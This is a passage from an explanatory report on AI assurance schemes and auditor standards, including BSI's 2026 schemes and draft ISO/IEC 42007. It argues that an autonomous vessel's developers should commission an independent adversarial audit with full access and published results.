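An outside tester has less reason than the developer to stop before finding a serious flaw. But that tester is only partly independent when the developer pays for the audit and decides what the auditor may see. An audit's value also depends on what the auditor examines, and many current schemes concentrate on management or normal performance.

In October 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI), which writes standards and certifies products, launched three AI assurance schemes. They cover high-risk biometric systems, the performance of large language models and the management of product risks (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). The risk management scheme is probably the closest fit for the Bauza. Judging by their subjects, none of the three mainly tests resistance to attack.

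In an earlier assessment, BSI tested Corsight's facial recognition technology on controlled data sets and checked for bias, resilience to degraded data and good governance, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body*. Degraded images are a reasonable test for fog or a dirty lens, but they don't show how the model handles an image designed to fool it.

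BSI also offers a framework with separate modules for subjects such as AI cybersecurity, resilience testing and data management. For the governance module, BSI (2026) describes three to four hours of training, a self-assessment and a verification of eight controls, after which the organisation can receive a Mark of Trust. A customer who sees a mark should ask which module it covers. Separate modules could also miss shared weaknesses, as separate reports can.

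Rules for auditors are still developing. An international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, already covers the bodies that certify AI management systems. *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (DIN, 2026), a draft on how to design assessment schemes for AI systems, is open for comment until 3 November 2026. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (also called BSI) has drafted audit criteria named A5. The consultancy usd describes the first part of A5 as a baseline that doesn't depend on a particular technology or use, so an auditor would presumably have to add tests for threats such as AIS spoofing.

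Qualified people are also scarce. In June 2026 the UK government and BCS, a professional body for computing, launched a consortium to write a code of ethics and a skills framework for AI assurance, and to establish what information auditors need from their clients. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, the profession has no agreed standard of competence and no body to enforce one. Buyers can't yet rely on a qualification to tell them whether someone is skilled at attacking systems to test them or only checks documents.

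Experts seem to want better attack tests as well as more audits. In the survey by Gekker and colleagues, specifications for top-level red-teaming came second among all priorities for cost-effectiveness, and protocols for auditing AI companies and systems came seventh for importance. Staff from Irregular, which sells both services, helped design the interviews and workshop behind these rankings. Independent reviewers who knew of this conflict of interest checked the paper, but the rankings are still opinions and don't measure what audits achieve.

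Until better schemes exist, the Plymouth team could write the auditor's contract itself. The team could ask the auditor to try to cause a collision by any route, with full access to the models and a stated number of days. The auditor's report would list the digest of every file tested, the attacks and combinations tried, the layers switched off and the changes that would invalidate the result. The team should also agree in advance to publish the report if the attack succeeds, because otherwise the harbour authority would see only the audits that the Bauza passed.
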